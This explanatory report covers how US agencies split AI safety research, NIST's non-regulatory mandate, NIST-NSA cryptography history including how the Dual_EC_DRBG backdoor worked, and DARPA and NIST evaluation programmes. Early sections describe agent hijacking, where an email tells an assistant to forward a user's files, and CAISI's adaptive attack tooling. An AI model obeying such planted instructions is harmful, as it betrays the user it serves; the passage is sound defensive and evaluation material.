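# How the United States divides AI safety research between mission agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

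## The agencies and what the law lets each one do

Several US government agencies do or fund research on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe, and none of them is in charge of that research. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department are mission agencies, which pay for research that serves their own tasks, such as defence or the upkeep of nuclear weapons. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds science that researchers propose. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department, works out how to test AI systems and writes guidelines for the people who build and use them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and was renamed again in autumn 2026.

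A contractor in a defence programme, a professor with an NSF grant or a tester at CAISI may discover a dangerous flaw in an AI model. Each answers to a different customer and works under different secrecy rules, and usually the discoverer cannot make anyone fix the flaw.

The agencies' work overlaps a lot. The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates federal research, listed 11 of 21 agencies as doing some work on the safety and security of AI systems in a table in its *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), including NIST, the NSF and the Pentagon's research agency. The real number is presumably higher, because the table has no column for the National Security Agency or the intelligence community's research agency, and the council left out some classified work.

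### Research, evaluation, standard, requirement

An AI agent is a model that can act for its user, such as an email assistant that reads mail and moves files. A stranger could send the user an email with instructions for the assistant to forward the user's files to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, security specialists call this agent hijacking.

*Research* on the problem means trying to find out why the assistant cannot distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's, and whether a change in training or design would fix this. The researchers may produce a paper, code or nothing.

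An *evaluation* is a structured test of particular systems. In a March briefing for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) described how CAISI tests for hijacking. The staff built an imitation of Google's office software, had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, and then attacked agents working inside it. They also built a program that keeps the attacks that work, varies them and tries again, to measure how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST said they built this program because security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model holds up against an attacker who adapts. The evaluation produces measurements of certain models on a certain test, which no one is required to pass.

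A *standard* is an agreed way of doing the thing. For the email assistant it might fix how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as a success, so that two laboratories testing the same product get comparable numbers. Companies, agencies and academics negotiate such documents in open standards bodies, and the result binds no one by itself. NIST also publishes guidelines of its own, which carry less weight than a negotiated standard but appear sooner. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is for "super intelligence", the term that federal documents have used for AI since late September 2026.)

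A *requirement* exists once someone with legal authority attaches a consequence to a test result. For example, a department could state in its contracts that it will not buy an email assistant if more than one in a thousand attacks succeed against it on the standard test. That limit is a policy choice, not a finding of the research or the test.

NIST's topic page on AI, first posted in 2017 and now titled *Super intelligence*, lists research, testing, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices, but not requirements. Research and testing overlap, because designing a test that measures what it is meant to measure is itself a research problem.

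### The mission agencies and the NSF

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) dates from 1958, when Congress authorised the Secretary of Defense to pursue advanced projects essential to the department's research responsibilities. It develops technology for the military services but does not have to follow their formal requirements. DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.122 billion for fiscal year 2024, which covered everything from biology to aircraft. It can classify a programme, but it publicly solicits proposals for much of its AI research.

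The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and its founders modeled it on DARPA. It works for the intelligence agencies, whose data and reasons for wanting a result are often secret even when the research itself is open.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and makes codes. It also helps protect national security systems, the government computers that handle intelligence, military command and classified material. Congress kept those systems outside NIST's remit, though the two agencies work together on guidance for deciding which systems qualify, according to PolicyRisk's summary of *Title 15* (2026). The NSA can withhold more information than any other agency covered here, because a 1959 statute exempts it from laws that would otherwise make it disclose its organisation or activities.

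The rest of the Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, has research laboratories in each military service. Gallo's *Defense Primer* lists section 4001 of Title 10 as the governing statute and notes that the budget category for operational systems also contains the money for classified research. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the budget how much of that category, if any, goes to AI safety.

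The Energy Department designs and maintains nuclear weapons and runs the national laboratories. Its Office of Science funds AI research that includes classified projects, and its laboratories partner with leading AI companies, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January hearing. The department also owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Nuclear weapons design is secret by law, so only people with clearances can judge whether a model's answer about it is accurate enough to be dangerous.

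The NSF has the fewest secrets of these agencies and the weakest ties to users, who are scientists to the extent it has any. Congress directed it to fund AI research and education, and it runs a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing power and data. Its programme managers generally inherit existing programmes and must submit proposals to panels of other scientists, whose rankings largely determine which ones get funded. Researchers publish the results in journals, and no agency has to use them.

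### How a DARPA programme runs

DARPA programme managers have far more freedom than their NSF counterparts, and other agencies have tried to copy this arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) describes it in detail.

DARPA hires programme managers from universities, companies or elsewhere in government to invent programmes. They serve fixed terms, generally three to five years, and about a quarter of them leave each year. A manager may consult outside reviewers but need not. The manager's office director and the head of DARPA must both approve a programme before it is funded.

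The manager then turns the idea into a hypothesis that testing could disprove. One current example is DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, a programme on AI evaluation in which NIST is a partner. Its managers object to testing AI systems with quizzes made for humans, because a system may answer differently when a question is merely reworded. Their hypothesis is that mathematics and better measurement can together guarantee what a system will be able to do and when. In its solicitation, DARPA divided the work into two technical areas, theory and evaluation, and added a government team.

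DARPA has no laboratories, so outside teams, called performers, do its research. In fiscal year 2020, companies performed 62% of it and universities 18%. DARPA can also sign agreements outside the usual procurement rules, which helps it attract firms that would otherwise never work for the Pentagon.

The programme runs in phases, with milestones that its manager set before it began. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* has two phases. HigherGov's copy of the programme notice, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, lists meetings of the lead researchers about six and twelve months after the start, monthly calls, site visits and a final evaluation meeting. If a team misses its milestones, the manager can stop paying it and move the money elsewhere. Most projects get three to five years.

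The last step is transition, the handover to an organisation that will use or maintain the result. DARPA stops at proof of concept. The performers outline how the result could be put into use, and a transition partner, often a military service, completes the remaining work.

This suits a hard technical question that somebody can answer within a few years better than it suits upkeep. A test for agent hijacking needs new attacks every time the models change, for as long as anyone relies on it, and the manager who wanted the test will leave before that work ends. The Congressional Research Service reports a complaint that the turnover erodes DARPA's institutional memory and leads to duplicated work, and it lists transition as an issue for Congress to consider. In the council's 2024 table, DARPA has a mark for AI safety and security but none for benchmarks and standards. Another agency has to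 maintain the test, and NIST is the obvious candidate.

### NIST's mandate

Congress founded the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1901 and gave it its present name in 1988. Its organic act, the law that establishes it, is in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Under that law, NIST keeps the national standards of measurement, helps industry with measurement methods and develops ways of testing systems, "including those used by the Federal Government". It may also research standards and test methods for computers, sign contracts, make grants and enter joint research agreements with companies. The law's list of functions mostly uses the verbs *assist*, *cooperate*, *advise* and *coordinate*.

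In the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, Congress told federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies wherever that is lawful and practical. The act also gave NIST the job of coordinating how agencies use private-sector standards. NIST was already the government's measurement laboratory, and this role made it the government's usual link to the standards bodies.

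NIST's AI duties come from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, and they form a separate section of the U.S. Code. Under that section, NIST "shall" advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI and take part in developing standards, but it "may" support measurement research on a long list of subjects. One is the safety and robustness of AI systems, including "assurance, verification, validation, security, control" and resistance to adversarial attacks. Another is auditing mechanisms and benchmarks for safety. In 2022 Congress added that NIST may set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail or come under attack. The law doesn't mention frontier models, but it permits most of what people now call frontier safety research while requiring NIST to do hardly any of it.

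Congress ordered NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework within two years, in collaboration with the NSF, the Energy Department and other organisations. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four functions: *govern* (decide who is responsible), *map* (work out where and how the organisation uses the system), *measure* (test and track the risks) and *manage* (act on them). The framework also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, reliability, transparency and fairness.

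A firm applying the framework to the email assistant would put somebody in charge, list what the assistant can reach, measure how often attackers hijack it and perhaps take away its permission to send files. The framework doesn't specify how much hijacking is too much, because NIST left each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk. This lets both hospitals and banks use the framework, but a company can follow it faithfully and still release a model that other people would consider unsafe.

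### What "non-regulatory" permits and forbids

NIST calls itself a non-regulatory agency. It can test a product and publish the result, as CAISI has done with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it cannot keep the product off the market or fine its maker. The AI section of the law also bars the framework from requiring any specific technology product or service.

Congress went further in cybersecurity. When NIST works on voluntary standards for critical infrastructure, it may not prescribe particular solutions, and no federal, state or local agency may use information that companies give NIST for that work to regulate them. The AI section has no matching clause. A developer that lets CAISI examine an unreleased model therefore relies on its agreement with CAISI and on general trade secret law to protect the information it shares.

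NIST does write documents that people must obey, but a statute or another body's order makes them binding. Its Federal Information Processing Standards bind civilian agencies but do not apply to national security systems. According to NIST, agencies have had no way to waive these standards since a 2002 law replaced the older rules. NIST's security guidelines became compulsory because the White House budget office told agencies to follow them, according to an archived NIST page. The budget office and the Department of Homeland Security still draw on NIST's guidance when they draft mandates, according to the CIO Council's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*.

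Federal agencies as a whole are not yet required to use NIST's AI framework. FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* reports that three members of Congress have proposed requiring it, which would be unnecessary if agencies already had to use it. Some state legislators have tried to encourage use of the framework instead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes a Washington State bill that would presume a company has complied with the law if it follows the NIST framework or a comparable international standard.

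### The mandate as a base for frontier safety research

The best argument for housing this research at NIST is that companies will cooperate with it. CAISI's agreements give it privileged access to models before and after release. Companies waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards, and the two sides share results in confidence. More than 290 organisations have joined NIST's AI consortium. Smaller firms seem content as well. According to News From The States, the head of the software company Moveworks told a House hearing that his firm follows many of the framework's recommendations. His testimony is weak evidence about the developers who matter most here, and weaker than the access agreements, because he is one witness and Moveworks does not build frontier models.

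But developers grant this access because NIST poses no threat to them, and the law offers no remedy if one dislikes the terms and declines. Since 2002, NIST investigators have been able to enter the site of a collapsed building and subpoena evidence, but the AI section of the law gives NIST no comparable powers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI systems still rest "entirely" on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they chose. That is an overstatement, since CAISI also runs tests, but it can test American companies' unreleased models only with their permission. Confidential sharing also means that outsiders cannot assume they will see unflattering results.

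Money is the second weakness. Congress authorised sums for all of NIST's AI work that rose from $64 million in fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million in 2025, and the section gives no figure for later years. An authorisation only permits spending; the money comes in a separate appropriation. CAISI's 2026 appropriation was up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). DARPA's whole budget is about 400 times as large, although most of it has nothing to do with AI safety. A bill that the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knew the right number.

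Obernolte's bill would also write CAISI into law, which Congress had not done when the committee voted. The centre was based on decisions by successive Commerce Secretaries, so a later Secretary could reorganise it. The executive branch can also change the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and in March 2026 NIST listed a revised version among its coming work. Under the plan, the Commerce Department also has to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

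None of these instructions weakens tests for hijacking or for help with weapons. But people use NIST documents because they see them as technical judgements, and each visible political edit makes that a little harder to believe. Mission agencies also face political pressure. In 2003, Congress restricted funding for DARPA's Total Information Awareness programme after an outcry over privacy. DARPA could lose that programme and continue its others, whereas CAISI has one small budget, and for now the Secretary can change its name and list of tasks.

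## How NIST, the NSA and DARPA divided computer security, 1972–2026

NIST has shared a technical field with a secret agency before. It began a computer security programme in 1972, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards, and within a few years it depended on the NSA to judge the government's first public encryption standard. The two agencies have changed how they divide the work several times since. DARPA took a different approach to computer security, paying people to build tools that find and repair software flaws.

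### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the Bureau asked for proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM offered a design based on its earlier Lucifer cipher. The Bureau had little expertise in cryptography, so it consulted the NSA. In 1977 the Bureau published the resulting cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

Outsiders were suspicious of DES because its key was only 56 bits long and somebody had changed its S-boxes, the lookup tables that scramble the data in each round of encryption, without explaining why. Both are roughly what one would expect from an agency that wanted a cipher it could break.

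The tables suspected of weakening DES turned out to strengthen it. Around 1990, academic cryptographers published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with chosen differences and follows how those differences spread. DES resisted it well. In an outside review of NIST's cryptography that NIST (2014) published, Microsoft security executive Steven Lipner writes that Lucifer with its original tables would have had an effective strength of much less than 56 bits against anyone who knew the technique. It is less clear how much credit the NSA deserves. Don Coppersmith, who helped design DES at IBM, wrote in 1994 that his team had known of the attack by 1974 and kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA.

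The suspicion about the key length was better founded. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so cutting IBM's proposed 64 bits to 56 reduced that number by a factor of 256. Lipner points out that a short key made DES easier to build into the chips of the time. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who also served on the review, knew of no technical justification for the cut and noted that the 56-bit version ran no faster than a 64-bit one would have. NIST has no written record of the decision. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

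The NSA's advice may well have strengthened one part of the standard and weakened another, and for more than a decade outsiders could not tell which was which.

### The 1984 directive and the Computer Security Act

In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of government telecommunications and computer systems. The directive covered some sensitive but unclassified information, and a 1986 policy broadened "sensitive" to include economic, industrial and agricultural data. There was a reasonable case for giving the NSA this role, since it employed most of the government's cryptographers and civilian computers needed protection too. But many members of Congress objected to giving a military intelligence agency so much influence over the computers of civilian departments.

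The Computer Security Act of 1987 divided the work by type of information. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year, would develop standards for unclassified federal systems, and the NSA kept responsibility for classified systems. NIST had to consult the NSA, but the Secretary of Commerce approved the standards, and the President could reject or change them.

In 1989, NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum that gave some of this authority back to the NSA. It set up a working group, half chosen by each agency, to review NIST's planned security techniques before NIST made them public and check that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, who could refer it to the President. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was resolved. Felten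 thought that if anyone had read this as giving the NSA a veto, the veto was inappropriate and possibly inconsistent with the statute. The corresponding paragraph of the 2010 revision still requires the review but no longer requires NIST to stop work during a dispute.

NIST's next two encryption standards suggest that the law had changed less than Congress intended. In the early 1990s, companies wanted a public-key standard that would let strangers both sign messages and exchange secret keys. NIST proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which the NSA had designed and which could only sign messages. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) recounts that supporters of the rival RSA system claimed the NSA was promoting DSA because it contained a backdoor. Lipner recalls a milder theory, that the NSA wanted to slow the spread of encryption. Almost all companies chose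 RSA.

The other standard was for escrowed encryption, in which two government agencies, one of them NIST, each held part of a master key so that police with a court order could decrypt a suspect's calls. NIST published the standard without the technical details because the cipher was classified. It had the legal authority to write standards but could not make people outside government trust them. Industry and some members of Congress fought the scheme, which had ended by the early 2000s.

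### An open competition

NIST chose the replacement for DES differently, through a public competition. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to propose a successor, provided the design was public. It accepted 15 candidates in 1998, and cryptographers, including the designers of rival candidates, spent the next two years attacking them at open conferences. NIST cut the field to five and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

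The NSA took part by reviewing the finalists, and in 2003 the government also approved AES for classified information. The agency's expertise was useful, and nobody had to rely on its judgment, because every competitor had a motive to find flaws in the others' designs and could publish any they found. Lipner calls the AES competition and a later one for hash functions examples of best practice. The internet pioneer Vint Cerf, also a member of the 2014 review, cites AES as a prime example of an open and transparent process.

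But a competition is slow and needs many outside experts willing to work on the problem for years. NIST did not run one for random number generators.

### How the suspected Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor worked

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, which a program called a random bit generator usually produces from a short secret seed. An attacker who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is.

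Dual_EC_DRBG is a random bit generator built on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Adding a point to itself *s* times, or multiplying it by *s*, is quick. Working back from the result to *s* is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible on an ordinary computer when the numbers are large enough. The standard supplied two public points, *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number *s*, and in each round it does two things:

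1. It multiplies *Q* by *s*, takes the x-coordinate of the result, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest as random bits.
2. It multiplies *P* by *s*, and the x-coordinate of that result becomes the secret number for the next round.

Suppose that whoever supplied the points had picked a number *e* and set *P* = *e* × *Q*. That person can take one round of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. The right guess gives the point *s* × *Q*. Multiplying it by *e* gives

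*e* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*e* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*,

and the x-coordinate of *s* × *P* is the generator's next secret number. From there the attacker can compute everything the generator will produce, and can check the guess against the next round of output. Anyone who does not know *e* sees two ordinary points.

### How it entered a NIST standard

The NSA contributed Dual_EC_DRBG to X9, a private standards committee for the financial industry, and NIST then based its own guideline on X9's draft. Felten observes that standards committees work by compromise and will often accept a harmless-looking proposal if one determined member wants it. NIST was supposed to judge the draft's contents independently, but it copied too much without doing so.

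Researchers gave NIST two warnings before it published the guideline in 2006. In 2005 they pointed out that whoever chose *P* and *Q* could have a backdoor. In 2006 they showed that the output was slightly biased, which on its own should have disqualified a random number generator. NIST could have removed the bias by dropping more bits in each round. This would also have made the backdoor impractical, because an attacker would have had to try far more than 65,536 possibilities. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

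NIST's staff later gave the reviewers several reasons. The Defense Department was already using the algorithm as specified, and the staff thought a backdoor was unlikely. The NSA had told them that the agency had generated the points in a secure, classified way. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves, and its staff spent their limited time on the parts of the standard they understood better.

They added a method for generating other points, but products seeking NIST's validation had to include the original ones. More than 50 validated products implemented the algorithm, and some versions of a widely sold library from the company RSA used it by default. Validation confirmed that a product followed the specification, so one with the suspected backdoor could pass.

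### What the 2014 review told NIST

In September 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA programme to put weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST's director then asked the agency's advisory committee for an outside review. The committee recruited seven experts, who each wrote a report.

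The experts disagreed about what the NSA had done. Felten thought it highly likely that the agency had created a backdoor. Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm, though he found many failures of process. Nobody has published the number *e*, which would settle the question. Nobody from the NSA attended the review's main meeting, and the NSA controlled the release of its own correspondence with NIST.

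A NIST staff member told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a backdoor, when they should have asked whether a standard ought to include an algorithm that could have one. As Felten suggested, NIST could have generated new points in a public ceremony, and then nobody would have had to judge whether the NSA was honest.

The advisory committee concluded that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but must be able to assess and reject it. It told NIST to hire more cryptographers, bring in outside experts and use open competitions where appropriate. It also told NIST's leaders to request changes to the legal requirement to consult the NSA wherever that requirement hindered their independence. Lipner added that NIST should track every objection to a draft until someone resolved it, and should publish an unclassified evaluation even when the NSA had done a classified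 one.

By October, NIST had removed Dual_EC_DRBG from the draft of its revised guideline (NIST 2014). NIST finished rewriting its procedures in March 2016 and incorporated the committee's recommendations. The NSA remained an adviser, which was sensible given its expertise.

### The unexplained seeds

The reviewers also worried about a more widely used standard. In 2000 NIST had recommended 15 elliptic curves for digital signatures, all generated by the NSA. For most of them, the NSA had supplied a seed, a string of numbers that a public procedure turned into a curve. The procedure stopped the NSA from choosing a curve directly, but if the NSA secretly knew that one curve in a million was weak, it could have tried about a million seeds and handed over one that produced a weak curve. In 2014 NIST could not say how many seeds the NSA had tried.

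The best available explanation of where the seeds came from was an anecdote. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who reportedly made them, had recalled deriving them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he did not remember the exact words. He died in 2023, the same year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the original phrases.

In October 2026, researchers using the AI model Claude found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from the clock, not from phrases (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). The program fed the current time into drand48, an ordinary random number generator, and tried its output 20 bytes at a time until a seed gave a usable curve. Valsorda rewrote the procedure and reproduced the results (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The seed for P-256, one of the recommended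 curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC.

This leaves very little room for cheating. If the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable curves from each, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The most detailed theory of a backdoor, by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many options.

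A billion options would still be enough to find a one-in-a-million weakness. But Koblitz and Menezes argued in 2015 that so many years of public research would probably have uncovered any weakness the NSA could have exploited in this way. Together the two arguments make a backdoor very implausible. Valsorda found no good explanation for why about half of the seeds that look valid never appeared in the standards. He suggests that the program may have had a bug, or may have skipped some candidates because it used the same random number generator to check seeds.

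Few practitioners were seriously worried even before this, but the rumours lasted for decades and, in Valsorda's view, harmed confidence in sound cryptography. The NSA could probably have prevented most of them by publishing a short program and a few timestamps in 2000. It may have lost the records, which is an argument for making NIST keep its own.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA has contributed to computer security by running competitions rather than setting standards. From 2014 to 2016 it ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs attacked and defended specially built software without human help. In 2023 it started the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that use language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. The health research agency ARPA-H was a partner, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave technical support.

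Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven that advanced to the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final. The organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used programs, mostly modelled on old bugs but newly written so that a language model could not have memorised the answers. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and its system ran for about 143 hours without human intervention.

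The scoring rewarded what a software maintainer would want, with up to six points for a working patch and up to two for an input that proved a flaw existed. Late submissions lost up to half their value, and teams lost points for inaccurate ones. Before the scored final, DARPA held three practice rounds, which exposed problems in both the teams' systems and its own.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
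|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

These are the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025); DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws. Teams spent an average of about $152 per task. By DARPA's count at the time, they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, engineers later reproduced 27 such issues, but some were not security problems. For example, the documentation of one affected program already warned users to expect that kind of error.

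All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source, but in March 2026 *OSS-CRS*, by Chin, Kim and colleagues, reported that the systems remained largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. They had been designed for the competition's cloud environment, which the organisers had since shut down. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Chin and colleagues had an interest in this finding because they were promoting a replacement framework, but they acknowledged that four teams had published standalone versions or instructions for running their systems locally. They moved Atlantis to the new framework and used Atlantis to find ten previously unknown bugs.

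DARPA had anticipated part of the problem and set aside another $1.4 million for teams that could show they had deployed their tools in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). The new framework's long-term home, however, was a private industry body, the Open Source Security Foundation, which accepted it in April 2026, as Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*. The foundation also hosts FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system, whose team has since reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36 when Woeste wrote. This is a good outcome for a DARPA programme, but it depended on people volunteering to rebuild the tools after the prize money had been paid.

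### How far the analogy with AI goes

Cryptographers can define security before anyone tests it. An attack on AES with a 128-bit key counts as a break if it finds the key with less work than trying all 2^128 possibilities, so even partial success can be measured. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. The HAWK attack halved the scheme's key strength, and the AES attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Cryptographers can check such figures and determine that no system in use is at risk.

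Nobody has an equivalent definition of a safe AI model, and tests of AI go out of date much faster than ciphers do. AES has been a standard for 25 years. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models beat the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built for AI models to attack, in the first round of testing. It also isn't obvious what should follow from such a result, whereas people stop using a cipher once someone breaks it. The testers have learned that the model is good at hacking, but somebody still has to decide who may use it and with what safeguards.

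Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The AES competition worked because anyone could attack the complete design, but the developers of the strongest AI models keep secret the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Felten's remedy for Dual_EC_DRBG wouldn't work for these models either. It was to replace two suspicious points, which NIST could have done in an afternoon. A frontier model has an enormous number of weights, produced by a training run that outsiders cannot repeat, and nobody can inspect them and rule out hidden behaviour.

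These differences are easy to overstate. AES has no proof of security, and people trust it because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Precise definitions also didn't protect NIST in 2006, when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG even though the generator had failed a clear statistical test. That happened because NIST was understaffed and deferred to the NSA, which had more staff and a conflict of interest, and NIST kept poor records of why. The same could happen just as easily with AI models, which the NSA now has a role in testing.

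The AI Cyber Challenge is probably the most useful precedent for the technical work, because DARPA knew where it had planted the flaws and could score the answers. Testers can also score answers to some questions about AI models, such as whether a hijacked email assistant sends a file to the wrong address. But they have no answer key for whether a model that behaves well in a test will keep behaving well afterwards.

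## NIST as independent evaluator of DARPA and IARPA research, 1987–2026

DARPA held the answer key to the AI Cyber Challenge itself. In many earlier programmes on language and vision, NIST held the key. It has done this for DARPA since 1987, when it was still the National Bureau of Standards, and later did it for IARPA too. Researchers call the arrangement the common-task method, and it works like this:

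1. The funder sets every team the same task, such as transcribing a news broadcast.
2. All the teams get the same training data, with the right answers attached.
3. The evaluator keeps back other data of the same kind, called sequestered test data, so that nobody can tune a system to it.
4. The evaluator, which builds no competing system, runs a program that scores every entry in the same way.
5. The evaluator publishes the scores side by side.

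Even honest researchers tend to write tests that suit their own systems, and DARPA was not sure that all researchers were honest. According to an abstract for the 2011 AAAS meeting in Washington, independent evaluation began as an attempt to guard against fraud and turned out to be very good at getting researchers to talk to each other.

### Speech recognition

The first test, in March 1987, fell well short of the method. The Bureau picked 100 recorded sentences and sent them to two contractors, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN. Each contractor then scored itself with its own software, according to *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987). BBN had written the 2,200 sentences from which the Bureau drew the test, and both contractors had the full list, so some of their systems used grammars fitted to the test sentences. Pallett warned that running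 the same test repeatedly to compare designs amounts to training on it. Visitors also read 30 sentences aloud to the machines, which processed three to five of them in half an hour.

Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, made the testing stricter. He had NIST create and maintain shared speech datasets, and he judged his programme by systems' scores on them, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The scores helped him justify the programme to sponsors. Researchers also used them to test many small changes and keep the ones that helped.

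The usual score was the word error rate. A program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the system replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose a speaker says "please send the quarterly report to the new office today" and the system writes "please send a quarterly report to the office today". It has made one substitution (*a* for *the*) and one deletion (*new*) in ten words, so its word error rate is 2/10, or 20%. A system that adds many extra words can score above 100%.

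In a 1995 pilot test on a public radio business programme, the best speech recognition system had a word error rate of 27%. By 1998 the best rate on radio and television news was 13.5%, according to NIST's own account, *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*. The recordings were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable. IBM's system had the lowest error rate in 1998, but NIST found no statistically significant difference between it and the systems from a French laboratory and Cambridge University. IBM's system needed about 2,000 hours of computing for each hour of speech. A faster system, which Cambridge built with a company, needed about ten hours and had an error rate of 16.1%.

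The word error rate counts all errors equally, though some matter much more than others. NIST tested how these errors affected search by having systems find news stories in the machine transcripts. It scored the systems from 0 to 1 on how near the top of their results they ranked the relevant stories. A University of Massachusetts group scored 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.508 with transcripts from a speech recogniser. The machine transcripts were good enough for search long before they were good enough to read, which the error rate alone could not have shown.

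### Search, translation, faces and forged media

NIST has used versions of the method in several other fields. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), for example, began in 1992, and DARPA co-sponsored the 1995 conference, according to Harman's *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)*. NIST gives teams a large collection of documents and a list of requests, and each system returns a ranked list of documents for each request. Nobody could read the whole collection for every request, so NIST pools the top documents from all the entries and has people judge their relevance. The answer key is therefore made after the systems return their results, and it omits any relevant document that no system found.

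NIST reports that TREC participants have doubled the number of useful documents a search returns. It also reports $3 to $5 in benefits to researchers for every dollar it and its partners spent, a figure from *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), which was prepared for NIST. It is hard to know how much search would have improved without the conference.

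In machine translation, NIST used BLEU, an inexpensive and consistent automatic score that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. Such scores can still rank the wrong system first. In NIST's 2005 Arabic-to-English test, Google had the highest BLEU score, 0.51, and the runner-up scored 0.47. But human judges gave first place to an entry that BLEU had ranked sixth, in which English speakers had edited the machine's output.

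IARPA started the Janus programme in 2014 to recognise faces in ordinary photographs and video, where people may look away or stand in shadow. NIST helped build the programme's first public benchmark, which had pictures of 500 people. In 2015 a face matcher already available to the government recognised about 41% of true matches when set to accept 1% of false ones. By 2018 a University of Oxford system recognised about 97% at the same setting. The Oxford researchers scored their own system, because the benchmark's answers were public. Publishing the answers made it easier for outsiders to take part, but removed the protection of withheld data.

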